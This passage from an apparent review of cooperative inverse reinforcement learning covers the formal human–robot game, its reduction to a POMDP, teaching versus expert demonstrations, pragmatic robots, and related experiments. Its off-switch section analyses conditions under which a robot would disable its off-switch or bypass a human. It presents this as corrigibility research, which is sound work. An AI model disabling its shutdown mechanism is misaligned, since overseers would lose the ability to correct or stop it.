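Three of the paper's four authors were on the list, and the fourth was their student. The first possible research topic was value alignment through methods such as IRL, using text and video as well as observed behaviour. Others included human inconsistency and trade-offs between people, both of which the two-player game leaves out.

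Open Philanthropy's reasons had more to do with building the field of AI safety than with any one theory, and they did not depend on whether the cooperative game was right or new. It expected a centre at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and to establish the subject more firmly within machine learning. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of.

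The funder estimated a 50 per cent chance that in two years the Center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field. Its grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the Center could spend in its first year, so the Center would need other donors to spend that much.

### Who paid for the paper

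In a later version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge support from the Center, the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley Deep Drive (a university centre for research on automated driving), and a programme on scientific discovery at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They also acknowledge a contract with DARPA's Defense Sciences Office and a National Science Foundation fellowship.

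The Center's grant can't have prompted the idea, because the colloquium had discussed the game more than two months before the Center announced the grant. The Future of Life Institute's grant is a more likely source, since Russell had promised work of this kind in his proposal, though his slides came before the proposal. Open Philanthropy had a part in both grants, because it had also put $1,186,000 into the institute's 2015 round, alongside Musk's money.

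Military research money was a significant part of Russell's support. Just before the Center opened, Open Philanthropy estimated that he had about $280,000 from DARPA and $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The paper's acknowledgements don't show how much each funder contributed, and even exact figures wouldn't reveal who thought of what, or whether the mathematics would have been different under a robotics grant. The subjects of the grants don't answer these questions either, because DARPA and a centre for automated driving helped pay for a formal definition of value alignment, and Russell's safety grant also supported ordinary human–robot interaction research. Besides the cooperative game, Kumar lists two other publications under the safety grant, one on a search algorithm and one on how guessing a person's goal helps a robot work with them.

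## 2016: the cooperative game between human and robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game at NIPS 2016 in Barcelona, a major machine learning conference. They start from the obvious way to use IRL for value alignment, which is to have the robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. They find two flaws in this plan, the same two that Russell illustrates with coffee.

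If a robot adopts the reward function of an owner who wants coffee, it will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this easy to fix. They give the robot one fixed objective, to increase the human's reward, and anything it learns about the human helps it do that. The state can record who is holding the cup, so the robot earns a reward when the human has coffee but not for having coffee itself.

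Their other complaint, that an efficient expert is a poor teacher, is harder to deal with. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never leaves the pot on the hot plate too long, so a robot that only watches won't learn what to do when that happens. It might learn more by asking what "the button with the puffy steam symbol" is for, or by trying to make coffee itself, even if its first attempts failed. Standard IRL allows neither.

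### The rules

A CIRL game is a shared-payoff game between a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write it as

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A_H is the set of actions open to the human, and A_R the set open to the robot. The two sets can differ.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human does a_H and the robot does a_R.
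- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each θ in it stands for one thing the human might want.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability that the game starts in state s₀ with a human whose parameter is θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

Play goes as follows:

1. Chance draws the first state and θ according to P₀. Only the human sees θ.
2. Both players look at the current state and choose an action.
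3. Both receive the reward for that state, those actions and θ, and each sees what the other did.
4. Chance draws the next state according to T, and play returns to step 2.

With θ fixed and the robot removed, the game would be an ordinary MDP. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, and the human's policy can depend on θ as well. Although the robot receives rewards, its policy can't depend on them, because it might then work out θ from the rewards without having to learn anything from the human.

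The reward function needs no term for teaching or learning. If a demonstration helps the robot do better later, the human shares the benefit, so the human has reason to teach whenever doing so gains more reward than it gives up. The robot has the same reason to ask questions. A human in a CIRL game will leave the robot uncertain about anything that doesn't affect its actions, whereas the teacher in Cakmak and Lopes's work aimed only to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

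Some of the game's assumptions are strong. The human knows θ exactly, and θ never changes. An explanation or a question must be an action in A_H or A_R, and it gets its meaning only from how the players use it. Both players also know P₀, so the robot starts out knowing how likely each θ is. If the true θ is missing from Θ, no evidence can lead the robot to it. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), studies a related model in which a robot follows a person's orders. It shows that in this setting, a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making bad choices indefinitely.

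### Replacing two players with one planner

The equivalent of an optimal policy in this game is an optimal policy pair, with one policy for each player, that earns the most discounted reward on average over P₀. Finding such a pair looked very hard because the game is a decentralised POMDP, a type of problem in which several agents work for the same reward but each has its own partial view of the world.

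In their 2000 conference paper *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman worked out how hard that class is. Computers can solve an MDP in polynomial time, and a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, like Fern and colleagues' assistant problem. With two or more agents who see different things, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, exponential growth gives 2⁵, or 32, while doubly exponential growth gives 2³², or about 4 billion. Bernstein and colleagues take their results as evidence that a decentralised problem is not just a POMDP "in disguise".

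A CIRL game, however, can be reduced to a POMDP. Decentralised problems are hard largely because each agent collects private evidence, so each has to reason about what the others have seen and what they think it has seen. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only the information all the agents share. Because the coordinator can't see an agent's private information, it gives the agent a rule for turning that information into an action.

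They illustrate the saving with two controllers who make one decision each. Both see a common signal, each sees a private one, and every signal and action has two possible values. A controller faces four combinations of signals and so has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the common signal only needs to give each controller a rule for its private one. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs to compare for each value of the common signal, or 32 in total.

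In a CIRL game, the coordinator tells the robot which action to take, since the robot has no private information, and gives the human a rule that maps each θ to an action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, both players prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The coordinator might tell the robot to prepare bread, and tell the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup.

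The coordinator then sees the human's action and updates its belief about θ. If the human prepares tomatoes, the probability of soup goes to 100 per cent. If the rule had been to prepare meat in either case, the action would have revealed nothing about θ. The coordinator's problem is therefore a POMDP, with θ as the hidden part of the state.

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that every CIRL game has an equivalent POMDP of this kind, with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of possible reward parameters. The proof shows that the coordinator can reproduce anything the two players do, and vice versa. The coordinator can issue instructions that match any pair of human and robot policies, because it has seen everything the players have except θ, and its rules cover every θ. The players can reproduce any coordinator policy because both can work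 out the coordinator's instructions and follow them.

An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the robot's. So in some optimal policy pair, the robot's policy depends only on the world state and its belief, and the human's depends only on those and θ. The robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its belief. The human has seen the same evidence and can calculate what the robot believes, so neither player has to guess at the other's beliefs.

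This keeps the hidden part of the problem small. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden part includes everything each agent has privately observed. If two agents each make one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about a million possible pairs of histories after ten steps. If the cooks never need more than two units of anything, the cooking game has 27 world states and two recipes, so there are 54 hidden states however long the game lasts.

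But the coordinator has many more actions to choose from than either player. With four actions and two recipes, the human has 4² = 16 possible rules, and pairing each with one of the robot's four actions gives 64 combinations. With ten recipes there are about 4 million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem may still be very hard. Malik and colleagues later eliminated the factor that comes from the human's rules, though *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that must decide how to help as it goes. The theorem will probably be useful for longer as a guide to approximate methods, because it shows that they lose nothing by tracking the belief and discarding the history.

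### Policies agreed in advance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an optimal policy pair is the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. Computing the pair centrally assumes that someone can program both players. The researchers call this "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest the results might help train people to be better teachers.

Two independent players face the same difficulty as the friends choosing between the station and the café. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that a human and a robot can each play a best response to the other and still earn less reward than they could. In his example, the human demonstrates a task in a place where lava plays no part, and the robot must later choose between a world with lava and one without. Half of the possible humans like lava, and the other half dislike it just as strongly. The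 human can demonstrate either of two equally good routes. If the players have agreed that one route means "likes lava", the robot learns the human's preference from the demonstration without any loss of reward. Without an agreement, the human picks a route at random and the robot guesses, and neither can improve on this alone. The opposite code would work just as well, but if the human used one code and the robot used the other, the robot would choose the wrong world every time.

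*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on learning to coordinate. Its methods let a human and an assistant who play repeatedly, with no prior agreement, eventually get at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would. But the human must also follow a prescribed algorithm, so the result doesn't show that ordinary people would do as well.

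### Apprenticeship learning in two phases

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then fit apprenticeship learning into the game by dividing play into two phases. The human and robot take turns acting in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. Abbeel and Ng's driving test followed this pattern, since a person drove for two minutes and then the machine drove by itself.

The deployment phase is simpler to solve. The robot won't see any more of the human's actions, so it can't learn anything more about θ. By Theorem 2, the robot's best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ under its belief, which is Ramachandran and Amir's result applied to the game. For example, suppose θ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the human's action reveals only that it is below a third. If all the remaining values are equally likely, the robot should act as if θ were a sixth.

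In the learning phase, the result depends on how the human chooses what to show the robot. The standard assumption is that the human acts as if no robot were watching, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. In the two-phase game, this means taking whatever action earns the most immediate reward, a policy written as π_E.

If the human follows π_E, the robot's best response is to use IRL to form a belief about θ, then maximise reward for the average θ under that belief. The methods of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart assume a human who makes mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat both as best responses to variations on π_E. In all these cases, the human's policy is fixed before the robot is involved.

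The game makes it possible to ask whether a human who knew that the robot was using IRL would still want to behave as π_E prescribes. If br(π) stands for the best response to a policy π, the robot plays br(π_E), and the human's best response to that is br(br(π_E)). Theorem 3 states that in some games

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E

so an expert demonstration isn't always the best thing to show a robot that expects one. The proof consists of a single example about office supplies.

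### Paperclips and staples

A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, so a human with θ = 1 wants only paperclips and one with θ = 0 wants only staples. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human acts once and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The human makes two items whichever option they choose, but the robot makes 100 items if it splits its effort and only 90 if it makes one kind.

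An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. One of each is the expert's choice only when θ is exactly 0.5. (All three options are then worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the expert breaks the tie this way.)

If the robot expects such an expert and sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Then 90 of either item would be worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

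A human who knows all this is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one paperclip and one staple, worth 1. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, rather than 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

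The point at which the human should switch from one of each to two paperclips is where the two totals are equal:

2θ + 90θ = 1 + 50

This gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the human switches between staples and one of each at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The human's best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, while the expert does so at only one value of θ. This difference proves Theorem 3.

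The robot has no reason to change its policy when it realises what the human is doing. If the human makes two staples, θ is now below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still the best reply. If the human makes one of each, θ is in the middle range, with an average of 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. Each policy is now a best response to the other.

The gain at θ = 0.49 is close to the largest the example offers. The human's choice differs from the expert's for only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all values, the total rises from 69 to about 69.27, or by 0.4 per cent, and even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that the loss is usually large. It also requires the robot's options to differ from the human's. If the robot could also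 make only two items, the human's best action would be the robot's best action too, so demonstrating it would lose nothing.

The result depends on the expert's rule for ties, which is to choose one of each when θ is exactly 0.5. Because θ has probability zero of being exactly 0.5, a robot that assumes this rule does not expect to see one of each. The human's departure from the rule works only because the robot still has a sensible response to that choice. If the expert broke the tie in favour of staples, one of each would be an impossible observation, and Bayes' rule would not determine what the robot should conclude from it.

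In the same example, the players can do much worse if they fail to coordinate. They could reverse the code, so that a human who wants paperclips makes two staples and the robot replies with 90 paperclips. These policies are also best responses to each other, and they earn an average of about 68.3, a little less than before because the human's own two items are usually the wrong ones. But if the human uses the ordinary code and the robot reads it in reverse, the average falls to about 25. A robot that ignored the human and always made 50 of each would do twice as well, at 51.5. Few people would use the reversed code for office supplies, since making what one wants is the natural signal, but in Hadfield-Menell's lava example neither route is more natural than the other.

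In these policies the robot never learns the exact value of θ, though in one case it wrongly concludes that it has. It learns which of three ranges contains θ, which is enough to choose among three actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Their theorems don't establish such convergence, and the game rewards learning more about θ only when that would change what the robot does.

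"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" concludes that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly instead of ones that maximise reward. A robot that treats such demonstrations as ordinary expert behaviour would be relying on a false assumption about its user. The paper notes that such assumptions are notorious for exposing faults in software, and cites an investigation of accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. But Theorem 3 shows only what an ideally rational human would do. Experiments on whether real users teach this way came later.

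### A simulated teacher on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could find the best policies by checking every possibility when the human and the robot each had three actions to choose from. Larger problems needed an approximation, which they developed for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They used Abbeel and Ng's result that policies with the same feature expectations have the same value. A robot that expects an expert demonstration will therefore try to match its feature totals, so the human should produce totals from which the robot can infer the right weights.

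The human first works out φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. The human then chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path. The first term is the reward the human collects during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression, and η sets its weight.

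Suppose a step at place A is worth 1, a step at place B is worth 0.9, and travel between them takes no time. An expert with ten steps spends them all at A and earns 10. A robot that allows for some randomness might expect a person with these tastes to spend 5.2 steps at A and 4.8 at B. With η = 0.1, the expert's path has a penalty of 0.1 × (4.8² + 4.8²), or about 4.6, and scores 5.4. A path with five steps at each place earns 9.5 and loses almost nothing to the penalty. The teacher gives up half a point of reward to show that B is nearly as good as A.

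Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have preferred to penalise the robot's eventual loss of reward directly, but this takes a lot of computation, so they penalised the difference in feature totals instead. The method therefore approximates a best response to a robot that uses IRL and doesn't compute the optimal policy pair of Theorem 1.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment with a simulated robot moving around a grid. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and fading with distance. Both players knew where these points were, but only the human knew the weights, which the experimenters drew at random from between −1 and 1. In the first half of each game, the human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the grid, while the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate the weights. In the second half,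 the robot started from a random square and acted alone.

In the paper's illustrated example, the grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. The teacher visits both, and the robot's estimate comes much closer to the true reward.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights for each number of features, using the same sets for both. The main measure was regret, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured how far the paths predicted from the estimate differed from those predicted from the true weights, and how far apart the two sets of weights were. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, and lower is better throughout:

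| Measure | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in the weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The teacher did better on all three measures, and the differences were highly significant. The F statistic, which compares the effect of the demonstration with the remaining variation, was above 962 on each. But with 500 matched pairs, even a small difference could be significant, so the averages are more informative. Teaching cut regret by 98 per cent with 3 features and by 73 per cent with 10.

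With 10 features, the error in the weights fell by only 13 per cent. The robot acted much better without estimating the human's actual reward much more accurately. This counts as success in a game where both players care only about the reward they collect, as it did for Abbeel and Ng's driving machine.

The "human" in the experiment was a program that was given its exact reward weights and the robot's learning method. Most people know less than this about their own preferences or their robots. The three measures also leave out the reward that the teacher gave up during the demonstration, although it counts in the game. The experiment therefore shows that a well-informed teacher can make an IRL robot perform far better, but not how much of the gain would remain after subtracting the reward lost during the demonstration.

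A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how rational the robot expects the human to be and plays the same role as Ramachandran and Amir's α. The teacher's regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ.

The three routes to the station, with rewards of −1, −2 and −3, help explain why. A robot with λ = 0 expects the driver to take each route a third of the time whatever the driver prefers, so it can learn nothing from the driver's choices. A robot with a very large λ expects the driver to take the best route every time, so it can't tell whether the second-best route is nearly as good or terrible. A robot with a moderate λ expects the driver to take the routes 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, and it would expect different shares if the driver had different preferences. A teacher can then use the proportions in a demonstration to convey how much better one option is than another, but a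 robot that assumes its teacher is a flawless expert can't use that information.

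## 2017 to 2026: solving the game and testing its predictions

The 2016 game changed IRL in two ways. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward while still unsure what it is, and the human can choose actions to inform the robot. Fern and colleagues had already built assistants that act under this kind of uncertainty, so results that need only the first change could have come from their work, while results that need the human to teach depend on the game. Researchers have since produced both kinds, and some of their experiments on teaching favour an ordinary IRL robot.

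### Leaving the off-switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the off-switch problem that Russell had presented at MIRI's colloquium. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- Act at once, by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the human. This is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's belief.
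- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so its value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

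Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Its options are then worth

acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

switching off: 0

waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The extra 3 comes from the 30 per cent of cases in which the human prevents a loss of 10. This illustrates a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a rational agent worse off on average. The robot gains from waiting only if the human's choice carries information. If the robot treated the switch as going off at random, waiting would be worth less than 4.

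Human mistakes weaken the incentive. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

which is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. In this example the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of +10 would tolerate an error rate of up to 5 per cent, and one that was certain would bypass any human who ever made a mistake.

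Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a noisily rational human, who errs less when more is at stake:

P(human lets the robot act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human in the example errs 27 per cent of the time and waiting is worth 4.3, so the robot waits. With β = 20, the human errs 38 per cent of the time and waiting is worth 3.2, so the robot acts at once. Sometimes people would want a robot to act without waiting for the human, as with a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

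They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to let the action go ahead as U rises. A correction is a human choice that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the incentive to allow corrections, but a designer can't simply add more. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and adding more reduced its usefulness by a larger amount when it had more actions to choose from.

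The human in this game makes the best choice available at the end rather than teaching the robot, and the robot plays a best response to that fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Fern and colleagues had used the same kind of cooperative objective, and the calculation could be done in a hidden-goal MDP that includes the switch among the user's actions. Doing IRL first and acting afterwards wouldn't give the same result, because a robot that has settled on the average reward compares only the 4 for acting with the 0 for switching off. The result therefore depends on helping under uncertainty and doesn't require the rest of the 2016 game.

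It also depends on the switch being the only source of information. A robot that could learn U some other way might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. Later versions relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers a robot that can't always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates the human's utilities. If the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

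### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

A pedagogic human chooses actions to inform the robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets them with that in mind. Each has to predict the other, which could lead to an endless regress. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) avoided this by looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting actions that are consistent with each other. The human follows Ramachandran and Amir's noisily rational formula, with β in place of their α, and a larger β means a more reliable human. Their Q counted only the reward the expert could get alone, but this Q is the reward the human and robot can expect to get together, so it includes the action's effect on the robot's belief. The robot uses the same formula to update its belief by Bayes' rule. Since Q and the belief depend on each other, the computer solves for both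 at once, working backwards from the end of the task.

In their simulated kitchen, a human wants soup, but the robot starts out thinking that salad is more likely. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot using standard IRL doesn't infer from this that the human wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup. The human does the same thing in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from how the robot interprets the waiting.

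With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human (β = 5), the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot made the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for an expert human and an IRL robot. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the rates were 29 and 24 per cent. Both partners differ between the two pairs, so these comparisons don't show which change matters more.

Malik and colleagues made larger games solvable. Solving the 2016 POMDP requires searching every rule that assigns a human action to each θ. But a planner working backwards from the end has already computed the robot's reply to each human action, so it can calculate the best human action for each θ and ignore the other rules. With three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with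 six in a third of a second. The shortcut works because the human has all the robot's information and also knows θ, so it is specific to games of this kind. It also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions.

The larger games produced behaviour that IRL doesn't predict. In the cooking game where the human wants either a sandwich or soup, the robot first prepares meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here it shows the robot that the human doesn't want soup.

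Malik and colleagues also varied each partner separately, with four recipes and three ingredients. This table shows how often the pair made the right meal when the robot expected a partner who made no mistakes:

| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot | IRL robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Ignores the robot, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
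| Ignores the robot, some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the human's teaching. A robot designed for a human who teaches did no better than one that used IRL and modelled the human as a flawless expert. However, an IRL robot that modelled the human as making mistakes was right only 75 per cent of the time when the human taught, so the choice of IRL model matters too. Working out how the human should teach required the game, but the robot could learn from that teaching without a model of the game.

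In a pilot study with 12 people, the evidence for a pragmatic robot was slightly better. Each participant cooked with both robots on a computer, and the experimenters told them which was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer". Each task lasted two turns. Across all tasks the pragmatic robot was only marginally better (p = 0.08), but it was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, the largest number tested. Ten participants preferred it. The labels may have affected these opinions, and ten of the twelve had technical backgrounds. Many participants also said they behaved the same way with both robots. One tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot.

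### Whether a robot should assume it is being taught

A robot that expects teaching can misread someone who isn't trying to teach. Suppose a robot sees a person take the pavement, and initially thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. Someone who ignores the robot will take the pavement half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. An IRL robot, which assumes the person is ignoring it, therefore lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 50 to 33 per cent. A pedagogic human would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that it is certainly forbidden. That conclusion is wrong if grass is allowed and the person took the pavement without trying to teach the robot anything.

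Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used this example to ask which assumption is safer. They proved that in any shared-payoff game the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic human and IRL robot
3. Expert human and IRL robot
4. Expert human and pragmatic robot

The proof has one step for each neighbouring pair. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with an IRL robot can't help. The proof defines teaching so that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the IRL robot as the expert does. The IRL robot is the best response to the expert, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't help either. The human's teaching doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it is no worse than ignoring the robot.

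Misreading an expert as a teacher is therefore at least as bad as misreading a teacher as an expert. But a designer can choose only the robot. The pragmatic robot is better if the user teaches, and the IRL robot is better otherwise. Under this ranking, the IRL robot has the better worst case, so it suits a cautious designer. A designer who expects most users to teach might still choose the pragmatic robot, depending on how much harm each mistake does.

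Milli and Dragan then used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants crossed coloured grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points a tile, which gave the robot eight possible reward functions to choose between. In one condition, participants were rewarded only for their own route. In the other, the experimenters told them that a learner would see their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. Participants who were teaching visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over them.

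As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the IRL robot did with people who were. But the IRL robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, where the pragmatic robot should have had an advantage. That difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that IRL is superior.

Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways or not at all. In the teaching condition, the pedagogic model fitted better than the expert model for only 70 per cent of people. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the IRL robot's hardly changed. This effect was too small to explain the result with real people, who must have departed from the model in other ways too.

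Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan showed that such a model can even do harm, because the robot needs to tell people's goals apart more than it needs to predict their actions. In one constructed example, a model makes the observed actions four times as likely as its rival does, yet gives a lower probability to the goals behind them.

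This work depends on the game because plain IRL has no teacher to compare with an expert. Its practical advice is still to consider an IRL robot and make it easier for people to teach. Malik and colleagues' table is consistent with this advice.

### What one action can reveal

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gave an example in which an IRL robot does badly even with a human who wants to teach it. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places one block, then the robot places the last.

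Suppose the human places a block at the side. An expert who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, an IRL robot raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot treats this as proof that the human wants the tall shape and adds the side block. Either way, the human can't get the wide shape. This happens whenever b starts below one third, and making the expert more reliable doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a perfect expert.

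A pragmatic robot can exceed the ceiling. It models a human who reasons about an IRL robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, because an IRL robot is then less likely to misplace the last block. If such a person always starts on top, a block at the side can only mean the wide shape, so the pragmatic robot assigns that shape a probability of 1 and completes it.

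Teaching here doesn't reduce the number of blocks in the right place, so it loses no reward. Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. They prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in any such game. In these games, the computer can find the policies about as fast as it could if the robot already knew the goal.

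The certainty also depends on a perfectly rational human. If the imagined IRL robot is moderately noisy and b = 0.2, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape to about 71 per cent with a fairly reliable human, but only to 31 per cent with an unreliable one. (These figures set the robot's reliability to 1 and the human's to 5 and 1, on the scale where higher is better.)

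Lazarski and Fisac say their result sheds new light on the worry that pragmatic robots are brittle. Their argument is that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model is accurate, and so gives the human more control. The example supports this for someone who knows how to use that control. It also shows the cost for someone who doesn't. If one user in five wants the wide shape, perfectly rational users would get the shape they wanted this often:

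| User | IRL robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Ignores the robot | 80% | 60% |

The IRL robot always builds the tall shape, so it satisfies four users in five. The pragmatic robot gives the wrong shape to anyone who wants the tall one and happens to start at the side. It satisfies more users than the IRL robot if more than half of them teach. If 70 per cent teach, as in Milli and Dragan's experiment, it would be right 88 per cent of the time, but that experiment used a different task, and Lazarski and Fisac didn't test their robot on people.

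This is the clearest case in which the cooperative game does something IRL can't, but it is very restricted because the human can't speak and has only one block left to place.

### Learning what each other's actions mean

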